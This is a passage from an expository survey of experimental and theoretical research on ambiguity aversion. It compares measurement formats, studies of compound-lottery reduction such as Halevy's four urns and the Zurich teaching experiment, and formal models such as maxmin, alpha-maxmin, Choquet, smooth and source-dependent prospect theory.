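Here "lower" and "higher" are the smaller and larger of the two ambiguous amounts, "known" is the amount in the account with the known chance, and u is a utility function. If α is one half, each account has a weight of 1/3, as in subjective expected utility. An α above one half shifts weight to the worse ambiguous outcome, which represents ambiguity aversion, and an α below one half represents ambiguity seeking.

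Published shares from this formula are 65.6% neutral, 24.7% averse and 9.7% seeking. A subject counted as neutral unless their α differed significantly from one half at the 5% level, so the shares depend on that test. Ahn and colleagues mention a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy that made no allowance for random error and classed only about 20% of 142 subjects as neutral. The designs also differed, so the test can't explain the whole gap.

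The estimates themselves give a way around the test. A bet on one ambiguous account has a weight of ⅔(1 − α), which is the same as its matching probability:

| Position among the 154 subjects | α | Matching probability of one ambiguous account |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.397 | 40% |
| 25th percentile | 0.467 | 36% |
| Median | 0.506 | 33% |
| 75th percentile | 0.562 | 29% |
| 95th percentile | 0.706 | 20% |

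Estimates for the middle half of subjects were within about four percentage points of the neutral 33.3%, which is roughly the tolerance in the Santa Barbara envelopes. Errors usually spread estimates out, so the true attitudes were probably closer together. A lenient test alone therefore doesn't explain the neutral majority, as long as "neutral" includes people who would give up three or four points.

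The estimated shares also depend on the formula. Some subjects matched every pair of accounts, including pairs with the known one. They may be pessimistic in general, giving too much weight to low payoffs whatever their source. When the researchers added a third parameter for pessimism or optimism, the averse share fell from 24.7% to 10.4% and the seeking share to 2.6%. They could not reject subjective expected utility for 64.3% of subjects. They tested for an attitude to ambiguity only in subjects who had failed a joint test of subjective expected utility, so neutrality was again the default. The published article does not report, as counts of attitudes, the figures of 60.4% consistent with expected utility and 21.5% averse that are sometimes attributed to a 2011 draft.

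Ambiguity seeking is especially hard to detect in this format because a seeker tends to put everything into the cheaper ambiguous account, and so does a person who is neutral towards both risk and ambiguity. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can tell the two apart only by assuming a particular formula.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reanalysed the same data without assuming a shape for the utility function. They calculated how much of the budget they would have to ignore for each subject's choices to fit each theory. The formula with α fitted better for 42.9% of subjects, and a rule that treats all three accounts as equally likely, without requiring expected utility, fitted better for 44.8%. The two tied for the rest. The best-fitting α was typically just above one half, which again means mild aversion.

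The 42.9% includes ambiguity seekers and people for whom the formula fit only slightly better, so it is not a count of averse subjects. But Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who treated the accounts as equally likely and made mistakes. Allowing for ambiguity improved the fit more for the real subjects than for the simulated ones, so at least some of the departures are real attitudes. They also warn that earlier estimates, including those from 2014, may have recorded inconsistent choices as attitudes to ambiguity.

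### How large the premiums are

A count of ambiguity-averse people doesn't show how much they would pay. Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018), in *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity*, measured this with 88 students at Tilburg University, four of whom they dropped for switching back and forth in a list. The ambiguous bag held either 7 orange and 3 blue balls or 3 orange and 7 blue, depending on a ball drawn from a black bag. Each subject took a short private look into the black bag, which gave them some idea of the odds but not the exact odds. They then valued €16 bets on each colour, using lists of 21 sure amounts.

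For each subject, the researchers estimated a belief about the black bag, an attitude to risk and an attitude to ambiguity. They then calculated what the subject would have paid with the same belief and attitude to risk but a neutral attitude to ambiguity. The ambiguity premium is that amount minus the subject's actual valuation. For example, a subject who thinks the two bags equally likely has an even chance of €16, worth €8 on average. If they would value the bet at €7.50 when neutral towards ambiguity but actually value it at €6.90, the premium is 60 cents, or 7.5% of €8.

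The average premium was 7.1% of expected value and the median 7.0%. That is about half the 14% that Cubitt and colleagues quote as typical of earlier studies, and they suggest that those earlier results may reflect pessimistic beliefs rather than aversion. The ambiguity was also milder than in Ellsberg's urn, since the chance of winning had to be either 30% or 70%. The gap in the €50 lists is almost the same, at 7%, but the match may be a coincidence given these differences.

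Individual premiums varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.6 percentage points and large premiums in both directions. The researchers estimated that 54% of subjects were ambiguity-averse and 21% neutral. They reported 27% as ambiguity-seeking, but that would bring the total to 102%. With 45 averse and 18 neutral subjects out of 84, the remaining 21 make up 25%. Attitudes to risk affected valuations about as much as attitudes to ambiguity, but people who were more averse to risk tended to be slightly less averse to ambiguity.

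Some of the spread must be measurement error. Neighbouring rows of the list were 80 cents apart, which is 10% of €8, so the average premium is smaller than a single row. A one-row error on one of the two ambiguous bets moves a subject's premium by about five points, but errors of that size alone wouldn't produce a standard deviation of 16.6. The middle row was exactly €8, so any tendency to answer near the middle would have raised the valuations of averse subjects and made their premiums look smaller.

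### The formats side by side

| Format | Subjects | Averse | Neutral | Seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice (Trautmann and colleagues) | 364 | 71% | not allowed | 29% |
| Buying price (Trautmann and colleagues) | 196 | 72% | 25% | 3% |
| Selling price (Trautmann and colleagues) | 89 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| List of sure amounts (Trautmann and colleagues) | 79 | 42% | 43% | 15% |
| List of sure amounts, with estimated beliefs (Cubitt and colleagues) | 84 | 54% | 21% | 25% |
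| Portfolio, formula with α (Ahn and colleagues) | 154 | 25% | 66% | 10% |
| Portfolio, with pessimism added (Ahn and colleagues) | 154 | 10% | 83% | 3% |
| Six envelopes (Charness and colleagues) | 272 | 8% | 60% | 12% |

The last two rows leave out 4% whom the tests could not classify and about 20% who were incoherent.

"Neutral" means something different in almost every row, whether two identical prices, two values in the same €5 step, an estimate that doesn't differ significantly from one half, or a switch at the right envelope. The subjects also came from different countries and faced different amounts of ambiguity, so the gap between the Dutch lists and the Californian portfolios can't be attributed to format alone. Comparisons among the first four rows are safer, because the bets were nearly identical and the same subjects made the direct choices and gave the valuations. In those rows,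 the share of seekers ranges from 3% to 29%.

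## Neutrality and the ability to combine probabilities

A subject may be neutral because they don't mind unknown odds, or because they reduce those odds to a single number. Someone who looks at an urn of unknown mix and simply decides that the chance of red is one half has no ambiguity left to dislike. If neutral subjects reason this way, ambiguity aversion may be little more than a failure to combine probabilities. But if many people can combine them and still prefer the known urn, aversion looks more like a taste.

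### The sum

Take an urn of ten red and black balls in which every number of reds from 0 to 10 is equally likely. With k reds, the chance of drawing one is k/10. The average over the eleven possible mixes is

(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 10) / (11 × 10) = 55/110 = 1/2.

The answer is the same for 100 balls, and for any belief that treats the two colours alike, because every mix with extra reds is as likely as the mix with the same number of extra blacks. Economists call this step the reduction of compound lotteries. It treats a two-stage lottery, which picks first the mix and then the ball, as equal to the single lottery with the same overall chances.

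A person might accept the sum and still feel that the unknown urn is riskier, since the real chance could be 20% or 80%. Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, shows that this feeling is mistaken if risk means variance, the usual measure of how widely outcomes spread around their average. Let a bet pay 1 or 0, and let P be the unknown chance of winning, with average μ. The variance of the payoff is the average variance within each possible mix plus the variance of the chance across mixes:

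E[P(1 − P)] + Var(P) = (μ − E[P²]) + (E[P²] − μ²) = μ(1 − μ).

Uncertainty about P does not change the variance of the bet if the overall chance of winning stays the same. A known 50% chance gives a variance of 0.25. If the chance is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, each case has a variance of only 0.16, because the result is more predictable, but the gap between the cases adds 0.09, which brings the total back to 0.25. This happens because the overall chance of winning determines the whole distribution of outcomes when only two are possible.

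Whelan reports that this result tends to surprise people. For most quantities that vary continuously, uncertainty about the average adds spread, and people may expect the same of win-or-lose bets. If so, part of what experimenters record as ambiguity aversion is ordinary risk aversion applied to a misjudged risk.

The intuition is sound, though, for anyone who bets on the same urn more than once. In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) considers two draws, with the first ball put back and a prize for each red. With five reds and five blacks, the bettor wins both prizes 25% of the time, one prize 50% of the time and nothing 25% of the time. If all eleven possible mixes are equally likely, the figures are 35%, 30% and 35%. The average winnings are the same, but they vary more with the unknown mix, so a cautious person should prefer the known urn. Halevy and Feltkamp suggested in 2005 that people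 learn this rule in ordinary life, where they often face the same unknown chance repeatedly, and then apply it to a single draw in a laboratory, where it no longer makes sense.

### Four urns

Halevy's experiment at the University of British Columbia tested whether the people who do the sum are the people who are neutral. It used four urns of ten balls, each red or black:

- a 5–5 urn;
- an unknown urn, with anything from 0 to 10 reds;
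- an eleven-ticket urn, where a ticket drawn from a bag numbered 0 to 10 set the number of reds;
- a two-ticket urn, where the only tickets were 0 and 10, so that the balls were all black or all red.

The ticket urns are not ambiguous, so anyone who reduces compound lotteries sees a 50% chance of winning with either one and prices them like the 5–5 urn.

Subjects picked a colour for each urn and named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A random offer from the computer determined whether they sold the bet or played it. Halevy paid for all four bets, so subjects could not hedge through a random choice of which bet to pay. A second round with other students raised the prize from $2 to $20, replaced the computer's draws with real beads in pouches, and let subjects practise by selling a $2 coin, for which the right answer is obvious.

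| Urn | Average price, $2 prize (104 subjects) | Average price, $20 prize (38 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Eleven-ticket | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| Two-ticket | $0.95 | $7.74 |

In the $2 round, the unknown urn was priced 18 cents below the 5–5 urn. The ticket urns were priced 11 to 13 cents below it, although nothing about them was hidden. The prices of the unknown urn and the ticket urns were statistically indistinguishable.

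Across both rounds, 28 of the 142 subjects (20%) gave the unknown urn and the 5–5 urn the same price, and 23 priced the 5–5 urn and both ticket urns alike. Twenty-two people (15%) did both. If the two patterns were independent, four or five people would be expected to do both. Halevy concluded that the failure to reduce compound lotteries is "the underlying factor" of Ellsberg's paradox.

Seventeen of those 22 named exactly half the prize for all four urns. They may have worked out the average value of each bet, or they may just have picked a convenient number. Halevy has some evidence that they were calculating. In the $2 round, 21% of the students who had taken an advanced mathematics course answered this way, against 10% of the others. In the $20 round the figures were 40% and 6%, but only four people answered this way, so the percentages must represent two students out of five and two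 out of 33. Without the 17, the association is still much stronger than chance would produce, but it runs mainly in one direction. Five of the six remaining people who combined the probabilities were neutral, while only five of the eleven remaining neutral people combined them.

The test is also unusually strict because two prices had to match exactly. A neutral subject who was careless with the on-screen lever would fail it, and would probably fail the test for reduction too. This makes 20% a low estimate of neutrality and exaggerates the overlap between the two groups. But carelessness can't explain the whole connection. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) corrected for measurement error and estimated a correlation of 0.86 between aversion to ambiguity and aversion to compound lotteries.

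### A looser tie among French students

Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, repeated the comparison in France with 115 students. Of these, 75 came from an elite engineering school and 40 from other subjects and institutions, so the researchers could check whether mathematical training mattered.

They made several other changes. Their urns held two balls, and the prize was €50. Subjects chose between each bet and sure amounts in one-euro steps instead of naming a price, and the experimenters paid for one bet drawn at random. A student filled the unknown urn in front of everyone by drawing two covered balls from a bag of 12. The researchers also added an urn with stated odds, filled in the same way from a bag whose contents the subjects could see.

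| | Halevy | French students, all | Engineers | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 142 | 115 | 75 | 40 |
| Neutral to ambiguity | 28 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Reduced compound lotteries | 23 | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| Did both | 22 | 13 | 7 | 6 |

Of the 30 neutral students in France, 17 did not value the urns with stated odds alike, compared with 6 of 28 in Halevy's experiment, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Among all the students in France, 17 did value these urns alike, and four of them were ambiguity-averse, all engineers. Halevy's rate was lower, at one in 23, but with so few people the difference just misses significance at the 5% level.

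Some of the loosening probably comes from the method. Students counted as neutral if they gave two bets the same value, and as reducing compound lotteries if they gave four bets the same value. With whole-euro steps, people will sometimes match two values by accident but hardly ever four, so careless students who counted as neutral would mostly not count as reducing compound lotteries. Abdellaoui and colleagues report similar results when they drop their additional urn, but that still leaves three values to match.

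The result for the engineers is harder to attribute to method. If neutrality depended on mathematical skill, more of the engineers should have been neutral, but only 20% were, compared with 37.5% of the others. About 15% of each group reduced compound lotteries. These results conflict with the link to mathematics courses that Halevy found in a much less selected group.

In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti (2023) ran two experiments with subjects of different levels of sophistication, some of them risk professionals. Ambiguity aversion persisted among the more sophisticated subjects, but it was no longer strongly related to their attitudes to compound lotteries. Among the less sophisticated, a dislike of complexity explained part of the attitude to Ellsberg's urn. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports that most of its subjects, students and policy makers alike,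 reduced compound lotteries when the stated probabilities were simple enough. Attitudes to ambiguity were much more closely related to attitudes to two-stage uncertainty when subjects had to judge the probabilities of the different mixes themselves.

### Teaching people to do the sum

People who can't combine probabilities may dislike ambiguity for that reason, or they may dislike compound lotteries because the odds seem unclear to them. Correlations can't show which explanation is right. In *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024) distinguished between them by teaching some subjects in Zurich how to reduce compound lotteries and teaching a control group the basics of a foreign language.

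They compared three accounts. In the first, people see ambiguous bets as compound lotteries, which they understand but dislike, so the lesson should change neither aversion. In the second, people see ambiguous bets as compound lotteries and avoid both because they can't combine the probabilities, so the lesson should reduce both aversions. In the third, people dislike ambiguity itself, and a compound lottery seems ambiguous only to someone who can't calculate its overall probability, so the lesson should remove the aversion to compound lotteries and leave ambiguity aversion unchanged.

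Among the subjects who had taken the lesson, aversion to compound lotteries almost disappeared, but ambiguity aversion stayed at a similar level to the control group's, and the correlation between the two became low and insignificant. The same held for bets on the prices of foreign securities, which people are unlikely to picture as an urn with several possible mixes. In the control group, aversion to ambiguous urns had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.71 with aversion to compound lotteries. Two measurements of the same attitude had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.77, so from the control group alone the two aversions could be mistaken for a single trait.

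Only the account in which people dislike ambiguity itself fits these results. A separate experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues also fits the idea that a calculation people can't do feels like missing information. Their 94 subjects discounted compound lotteries for a €50 prize by an average of €0.36 when the overall chance of winning was 1/12, €1.20 when it was 1/2 and €2.23 when it was 11/12. Aversion to ambiguous gains often grows in the same way as winning becomes likelier. In this experiment, however, the increase was clear only among subjects who had valued the compound lotteries before the simple ones.

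The Zurich lesson is a limited test of whether aversion is an error, because it taught people to combine probabilities that someone had given them. Nobody gives subjects the probabilities for an unknown urn, so even a subject who had learned the method perfectly would lack the numbers to put into it. The experiment shows that poor arithmetic doesn't cause ambiguity aversion, but subjects might still have changed their minds if someone had given them a reason to treat the colours as equally likely.

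A second teaching experiment also seems to have found an effect of a different size. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite 2012 work by Halevy in which 20% to 30% of subjects were still not neutral to ambiguity after learning to reduce compound lotteries. If those subjects were initially like the 2007 subjects, four fifths of whom were not neutral, the lesson made most of them neutral.

### Turning down a bet that can't be worse

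Jabarian's bet on two matching balls is another way to test the idea that ambiguity aversion is an error, because the unknown urn can never offer a worse chance of winning than the known one.

Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, offered such bets online to a sample of Americans representative in age and sex. The sample had 708 people after the researchers removed those who failed attention and consistency checks. Each bet had a $3 prize, and subjects valued it by choosing between the bet and sure amounts in steps of ten cents.

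| Bet | Chance of winning | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| One ball, known urn | 50% | $1.18 |
| Two matching balls, known urn | 50% | $1.10 |
| One ball, unknown urn | unknown | $1.06 |
| Two matching balls, urn filled by a stated lottery (158 subjects) | 67% | $1.04 |
| Two matching balls, unknown urn | 50% to 100% | $1.01 |
| Three matching balls, known urn (192 subjects) | 25% | $0.98 |

Jabarian and Lazarus found that 55% of subjects valued the unknown urn's two-ball bet below a bet with a known 50% chance. They conclude that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake rather than because they fear a worse outcome.

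The prices support a different reading at least as well, because people evidently pay less for a bet that takes more steps to describe. The 55% comes from comparing a bet on two balls from the unknown urn with a bet on one ball from the known urn. Half of the 17-cent gap between those bets already appears between bets on one ball and two balls from the known urn, where the chance of winning is 50% in both cases and there is no ambiguity.

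For the urn filled by a stated lottery, the experimenters told subjects that every mix of its 100 balls was equally likely, which makes the chance of two matching balls 67%. Subjects still valued this bet about 13 cents below the known 50% chance, and the discount was not significantly smaller than the one for the unknown urn. So people put a lower value on much better odds that they could in principle have worked out, and the missing information about the unknown urn added little or nothing to the discount. Prices seem to have followed the odds only loosely, since subjects valued the bet on three matching balls at 98 cents on average when its average payout was only 75 cents.

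Jabarian and Lazarus give two arguments against putting the result down to misunderstanding. First, they asked 179 subjects to value two-ball bets on urns with limits on the number of reds. The average was $0.99 for 40 to 60 reds, $1.32 for 60 to 100 and $2.08 for 95 to 100, so subjects did see that a lopsided urn is better. But it is much easier to see that two balls from a nearly all-red urn will probably match than to see that an even mix is the worst case and that an unknown urn can therefore only be as good or better. Second, these subjects showed the paradox as strongly as everyone else. However, only about half of them had answered the questions about limits first, and the estimate is imprecise enough that those questions could have removed as much as 11 of the 17 cents for the people who did.

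Much of this may come from a mistake in combining probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn at one half may treat two draws from it like two coin tosses, and so put the chance of a match at one half as well. But a red first ball makes it more likely that the urn is mostly red, and so that the second ball will be red too. Jabarian and Lazarus tested for this mistake by having 192 subjects value a bet on matching balls from two separately filled unknown urns, which can have a less than 50% chance of winning. The subjects valued it almost the same as a bet on matching balls from one unknown urn. Jabarian and Lazarus acknowledge that they can't rule out the mistake as an explanation.

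The experiment therefore shows a strong dislike of complicated bets, or a strong tendency to misjudge them, and is much weaker evidence about ambiguity. Both could lower the price people put on a bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn, but the two-ball bet is far harder to work out than his, so the size of the mistakes people make on it can't be assumed to apply to his.

### Error or considered preference

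People who see ambiguity aversion as an error point out that those who combine stated probabilities exactly are usually neutral. In Halevy's sample and the French sample together, 35 of the 40 people who did so were neutral. Among the Dutch adults, the near-neutral group tended to be more educated and more numerate than the others, and neutral students in Santa Barbara did well at persuading their partners. If aversion came from careful reflection, the people best equipped to reflect should show it at least as often as everyone else.

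People who can combine probabilities can still depart from neutrality. Examples include French engineers, the sophisticated subjects of Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, the Zurich subjects who had taken the lesson, and Savage, who knew the argument for neutrality well. Only five of the 257 people in Halevy's and the French experiments both combined the probabilities and were not neutral, but this doesn't show how rare such people are, because so few subjects passed the strict test for combining them. The Zurich experiment is better evidence because it taught subjects to combine probabilities instead of looking for people who already could.

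The two sides partly disagree about what counts as an error. Most people consider it a mistake to value one stated 50% chance less than another, and subjects largely stop doing so once they learn to combine the probabilities. Valuing the unknown urn at one half also requires treating every mix and its mirror image as equally likely, and declining to do that is not an arithmetic error. Raiffa's coin weakens this defence because it gives a 50% chance without any assumption about the mix. But someone can fully understand the argument and still want the known urn because they dislike the bet they hold after the coin is tossed.

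Neutrality doesn't require combining probabilities either. A subject may think, "I know nothing that favours red over black, so it's fifty-fifty", without imagining the possible mixes or averaging over them. The same person may have trouble with a ticket urn, which shows the possible mixes and requires a calculation. This could explain why, in the French experiment, 17 of the 30 neutral students valued the unknown urn like the known one but valued the urns with stated odds differently.

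## What the formal models allow

Theorists built most models of ambiguity to describe people who always prefer known probabilities. To fit the experiments, a model must also let this preference change with the probability of winning, because the same person may prefer an ambiguous 10% chance of a prize to a known one, yet prefer a known 50% chance to an ambiguous one.

Two bets show which models can describe such a person. In the first, an unlikely gain, a bag holds balls of ten colours in an unknown mix, and the person wins if their own colour is drawn. In the second, an even gain, the bag holds only two colours. The person treats the colours alike, so a neutral person would have matching probabilities of 0.10 and 0.50. According to *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025), ambiguity models usually reduce to expected utility when the probabilities are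 known. In such a model, if the prize has a utility of 1 and no prize a utility of 0, a bet's value therefore equals its matching probability, m.

### Maxmin expected utility

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the formula

V(f) = min over p in P of Eₚ[u(f)].

Here f is a bet, u is the person's utility function, and P is the set of probability distributions they consider possible (their priors). Eₚ[u(f)] is the bet's average utility if p is the right distribution. The person judges every bet by the prior that gives it the lowest average utility.

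The formula has no separate parameter for attitude, so P has to represent both what the person believes and how cautious they are. P may be wider for one source of uncertainty than for another, and it may make aversion stronger at some likelihoods. But the formula can't produce ambiguity seeking in either bet if the person treats the colours alike. Each colour's m is its lowest chance anywhere in P, so it is no higher than the colour's chance under any single prior in P. The ten chances under that prior sum to 1, so the ten values of m sum to at most 1, and if they are equal, each is at most 0.10. With two colours, each is at most 0.50. For a loss, the worst prior is the one with the highest chance of losing, so the person is averse there too.

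Maxmin's priors are less constrained when an experimenter asks about only one colour. Someone whose priors put purple between 15% and 18% would value a bet on purple like a known 15% chance, and a bet against purple like a known 82% chance. These are almost exactly the typical answers in Dimmock and colleagues' American survey, and an experimenter would read them as ambiguity seeking for an unlikely gain and ambiguity aversion for a likely one. But maxmin can fit them only by assuming that people thought purple much more common than the average colour, though they had no apparent reason to.

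Bets on all the events rule this out. A pair's matching probability must be at least the sum of its two members' matching probabilities, because the prior that is worst for the pair still gives each member at least the chance it has under that member's own worst prior. With three events, this means mc ≥ 2ms, where mc and ms are the average matching probabilities for pairs and for single events. This is equivalent to b ≥ a, so aversion must be at least as large as insensitivity. The person with the line m(p) = 0.08 + 0.7p has b = 0.14 and a = 0.30, and so violates this condition whatever they believe. Henkel's weather bettors also violated it on average, with b = −0.13 and a = 0.46.

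### Putting weight on the best case

Alpha-maxmin adds the best prior to the worst:

V(f) = α · min over p in P of Eₚ[u(f)] + (1 − α) · max over p in P of Eₚ[u(f)].

The α-maxmin model applies Hurwicz's criterion to a set of priors P. The weight α on the worst case represents the person's attitude, and α = 1 gives maxmin. According to *Unanimity of two selves in decision making*, this model has received the most attention among theories that try to capture mixed attitudes. In the standard version, α stays the same across likelihoods, sources, gains and losses, while P may differ between sources.

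Take again the person who gives a "10%" event a chance of anywhere from 7% to 37%, and a "50%" event anywhere from 35% to 65%. Such a person trusts the belief that the colours are equally likely only 70%, and allows that the other 30% could go anywhere. Their matching probability for an event to which they would otherwise give a chance of p is

m = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − α),

which is above 0.10 for the unlikely gain if α is below 0.9, and below 0.50 for the even gain if α is above 0.5. So any α between those limits produces seeking for the first bet and aversion for the second. The insensitivity line corresponds to α = 0.73.

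A single bet can't identify α, because different combinations of α and P can produce the same matching probability. A matching probability of 0.43 for the even gain fits α = 0.73 with a range of 35% to 65%, α = 1 with a range of 43% to 57%, and α = 0.57 with a range of 0 to 100%. To separate attitude from perceived ambiguity, an experimenter needs bets at several likelihoods.

### Choquet expected utility

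Schmeidler's other model, also from 1989, drops the set of priors. For a bet that pays x if event E happens and a smaller amount y otherwise,

V = ν(E) · u(x) + [1 − ν(E)] · u(y).

The function ν, called a capacity, gives each event a number from 0 to 1. An event never gets a smaller number than one it contains, but the numbers for separate events need not add up to the number for their union. (With more than two outcomes, the person ranks them from best to worst, and each outcome's weight is the increase in ν when its event is added to those of the better outcomes.) For the two bets, m is ν(E). The capacity combines beliefs and attitude, and both may vary with likelihood and source because every event has its own number. The line 0.08 + 0.7p is a valid capacity, so Choquet expected utility also allows ambiguity seeking for the unlikely gain and ambiguity aversion for the even-chance one.

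All three models, though, rule out the fourfold pattern's combination of ambiguity aversion for even-chance gains and ambiguity seeking for even-chance losses. A bet that loses €20 if a red ball comes up amounts to paying €20 for certain and getting it back if black comes up. In these models, subtracting the same amount of utility from every outcome lowers the value of all options equally and doesn't change their ranking. A person who is ambiguity-averse when betting to win €20 on black must therefore also be ambiguity-averse when facing a loss of €20 on red.

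Kocher and colleagues created losses this way, by taking back money they had already handed out. Most of their non-neutral subjects avoided the ambiguous bag for the even gain, and most chose it for the even loss. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, and a subject who followed any of the three models would have shown the same attitude to ambiguity both times.

### The smooth model

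Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's model of 2005 uses all the priors instead of the extremes:

V(f) = Σ μ(p) · φ(Eₚ[u(f)]), summed over the priors p.

Here μ(p) is how likely the person thinks it is that p is the right distribution, and φ is an increasing function that represents their attitude to ambiguity. A concave φ, which flattens as it rises, means aversion, a straight line means neutrality, and a convex φ means seeking. The beliefs μ may differ between sources, but φ stays the same for a given person.

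Suppose the chance of an even gain is either 30% or 70%, with both equally likely, and φ(z) = −e^(−θz). The matching probability is 0.48 for θ = 1, 0.37 for θ = 10 and 0.31 for θ = 100. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) explains that the smooth model becomes practically identical to maxmin as θ grows.

A concave φ puts the matching probability m below the average chance at every likelihood, so it rules out ambiguity seeking for either bet. But the model only requires φ to increase. If φ rises three times as steeply between 0.1 and 0.4 as elsewhere, an unlikely gain whose chance is either 0 or 20% has a matching probability of 0.13, which is above its average chance of 10% and so implies ambiguity seeking. The same φ gives the even gain from the previous paragraph a matching probability of 0.40, which implies ambiguity aversion.

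In the smooth model, φ responds to expected utility rather than to likelihood. For someone whose utility is proportional to money, a bet with a chance of either 0 or 20% of winning €200 has average winnings of either €0 or €40. So does a bet with a chance of either 0 or 100% of winning €40. The model therefore treats the two bets as identical, although the average chance of winning is 10% in the first and 50% in the second. It can reproduce likelihood insensitivity only while the prize stays the same.

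This dependence on utility does help explain a different finding. In the three earlier models, a bonus that adds the same utility to every outcome leaves aversion unchanged. *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion* (Baillon and Placido, 2019) rejected this prediction, and much of its evidence pointed to aversion that falls as people become better off. A φ that becomes less curved at higher utility can reproduce that pattern. But people who are better off might also see less ambiguity, and the standard smooth model keeps both beliefs and φ fixed. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) lets both vary with how good the option is and describes choices that would distinguish changes in φ from changes in beliefs.

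### Prospect theory with source functions

Mohammed Abdellaoui and co-authors developed the source version of prospect theory in 2011. The value of a bet that wins x if E happens is

V = w_S(P(E)) · u(x).

P(E) is the person's own probability for event E, S is the source of uncertainty, and w_S is the weighting function for that source. Known probabilities are another source, with their own function w_K. A person's attitude to ambiguity is the difference between w_S and w_K. The matching probability m(p) is the known chance that gets the same weight as an ambiguous event with P(E) = p. For example, if w_K(p) = 0.05 + 0.85p and w_S(p) = 0.118 + 0.595p, then m(p) = 0.08 + 0.7p.

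Each source of uncertainty may have its own weighting function, each function may be nonlinear in likelihood, and losses may have separate functions. Yet a single pair of functions is enough for all four cases, because prospect theory measures outcomes from a reference point and applies the weight to the event that causes the loss. An ambiguous 50% chance of a loss is then treated like a known 43% chance, which makes the person ambiguity-seeking. A Choquet maximiser with the same functions assigns the 43% to the event that avoids the loss, and so treats the ambiguous chance of a loss like a known 57% chance.

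The table applies each model to all four cases. Each number is the known chance of winning or losing that the person finds as good as the ambiguous one. Maxmin and alpha-maxmin use the priors of the person who trusts their belief 70%.

| Model | 10% gain | 50% gain | 10% loss | 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0.07, averse | 0.35, averse | 0.37, averse | 0.65, averse |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.73 | 0.15, seeking | 0.43, averse | 0.29, averse | 0.57, averse |
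| Choquet, ν = 0.08 + 0.7p | 0.15, seeking | 0.43, averse | 0.29, averse | 0.57, averse |
| Smooth, concave φ | below 0.10, averse | below 0.50, averse | above 0.10, averse | above 0.50, averse |
| Prospect theory | 0.15, seeking | 0.43, averse | 0.15, averse | 0.43, seeking |

### Gains and losses on stock indices

*Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) agrees with the table's ranking. It reports two experiments that used bets on stock indices to measure matching probabilities for gains and for losses. If people gave each event a single probability, the two measurements would be equal, even for people who depart from expected utility in other ways. The measurements differed, following the fourfold pattern. Prospect theory fitted the data best, and alpha-maxmin and Choquet expected utility fitted less well. Models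 with a uniform ambiguity attitude, such as maxmin, were inconsistent with most of the subjects' behaviour.

Prospect theory had an advantage in this comparison, since a model with separate functions for each source and for gains and losses rules out very little. The rejection of the uniform models is more informative, because they made definite predictions that failed.

*Source-Dependence of Utility and Loss Aversion* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013) also supports models in which ambiguity changes the weights of events over models, like the smooth one, in which it changes utility. The study measured utility for 75 economics students in Rotterdam, once with an urn of five red and five black balls and once with an urn of ten balls in an unknown mix.

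The researchers' method works whatever weights a person gives to the events. They start from a gain fixed in an earlier stage and use a series of choices to find how far a possible loss can grow beyond €300 before that gain only just makes up for the increase. Further choices find the higher gain that would make up for the same increase in the loss again. The two increases in gain must be equal in utility because the weights enter both in the same way. Repeating this traces out the whole utility curve. The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the curve and the extra weight on losses were the same for both urns, but with 75 students and hypothetical stakes of up to thousands of euros, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

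### A bet that hedges two unknowns

Alpha-maxmin did worse in a test based on a thought experiment by the economist Larry Epstein, reported in *Discriminating Between Models of Ambiguity Attitude* (Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, 2019). Each of 97 students at Tilburg valued €20 bets on a card drawn from a deck of five black and five red cards. The deck had either one or four spades and either one or four hearts. Two balls were drawn from a bag with an unknown mix of balls numbered 1 and 4, one to set the number of spades and the other the number of hearts. One bet paid if the card was a spade, and another paid if it was a heart. A third paid if the card was either a spade or a heart and a die then showed an even number.

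| Chance of winning | 1 spade, 1 heart | 1 spade, 4 hearts | 4 spades, 1 heart | 4 spades, 4 hearts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a spade | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Bet on a heart | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Bet with the die | 10% | 25% | 25% | 40% |

All three bets have a worst case of 10% and a best case of 40%, so they have the same value under alpha-maxmin, whatever α is. Under the smooth model, a subject with a concave φ prefers the die because it evens out the chances of winning in the two middle decks. With φ(z) = √z and four equally likely decks, the matching probability is 23.7% for the die and 22.5% for a single suit, a difference worth about 25 cents.

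In a control condition, one ball set both numbers, so the two middle decks were impossible and neither model gave any reason to prefer the die. Cubitt and his co-authors identified ambiguity attitudes separately, using one bet on five known cards and another on an unknown number of cards. They classified 31 students as ambiguity-averse, 50 as neutral and 16 as seeking.

The averse students valued the die bet €1.06 above the single suits when there were two balls, but only €0.12 above them when there was one. The gap was therefore about €0.95 larger with two balls, with a margin of error of about €0.85. Counting differences of up to 20 cents as zero, the gap was larger with two balls for 17 of the 31 students, smaller for 7 and unchanged for 7. If alpha-maxmin were right and the differences were only noise, a split that lopsided in favour of the smooth model would occur about 3% of the time.

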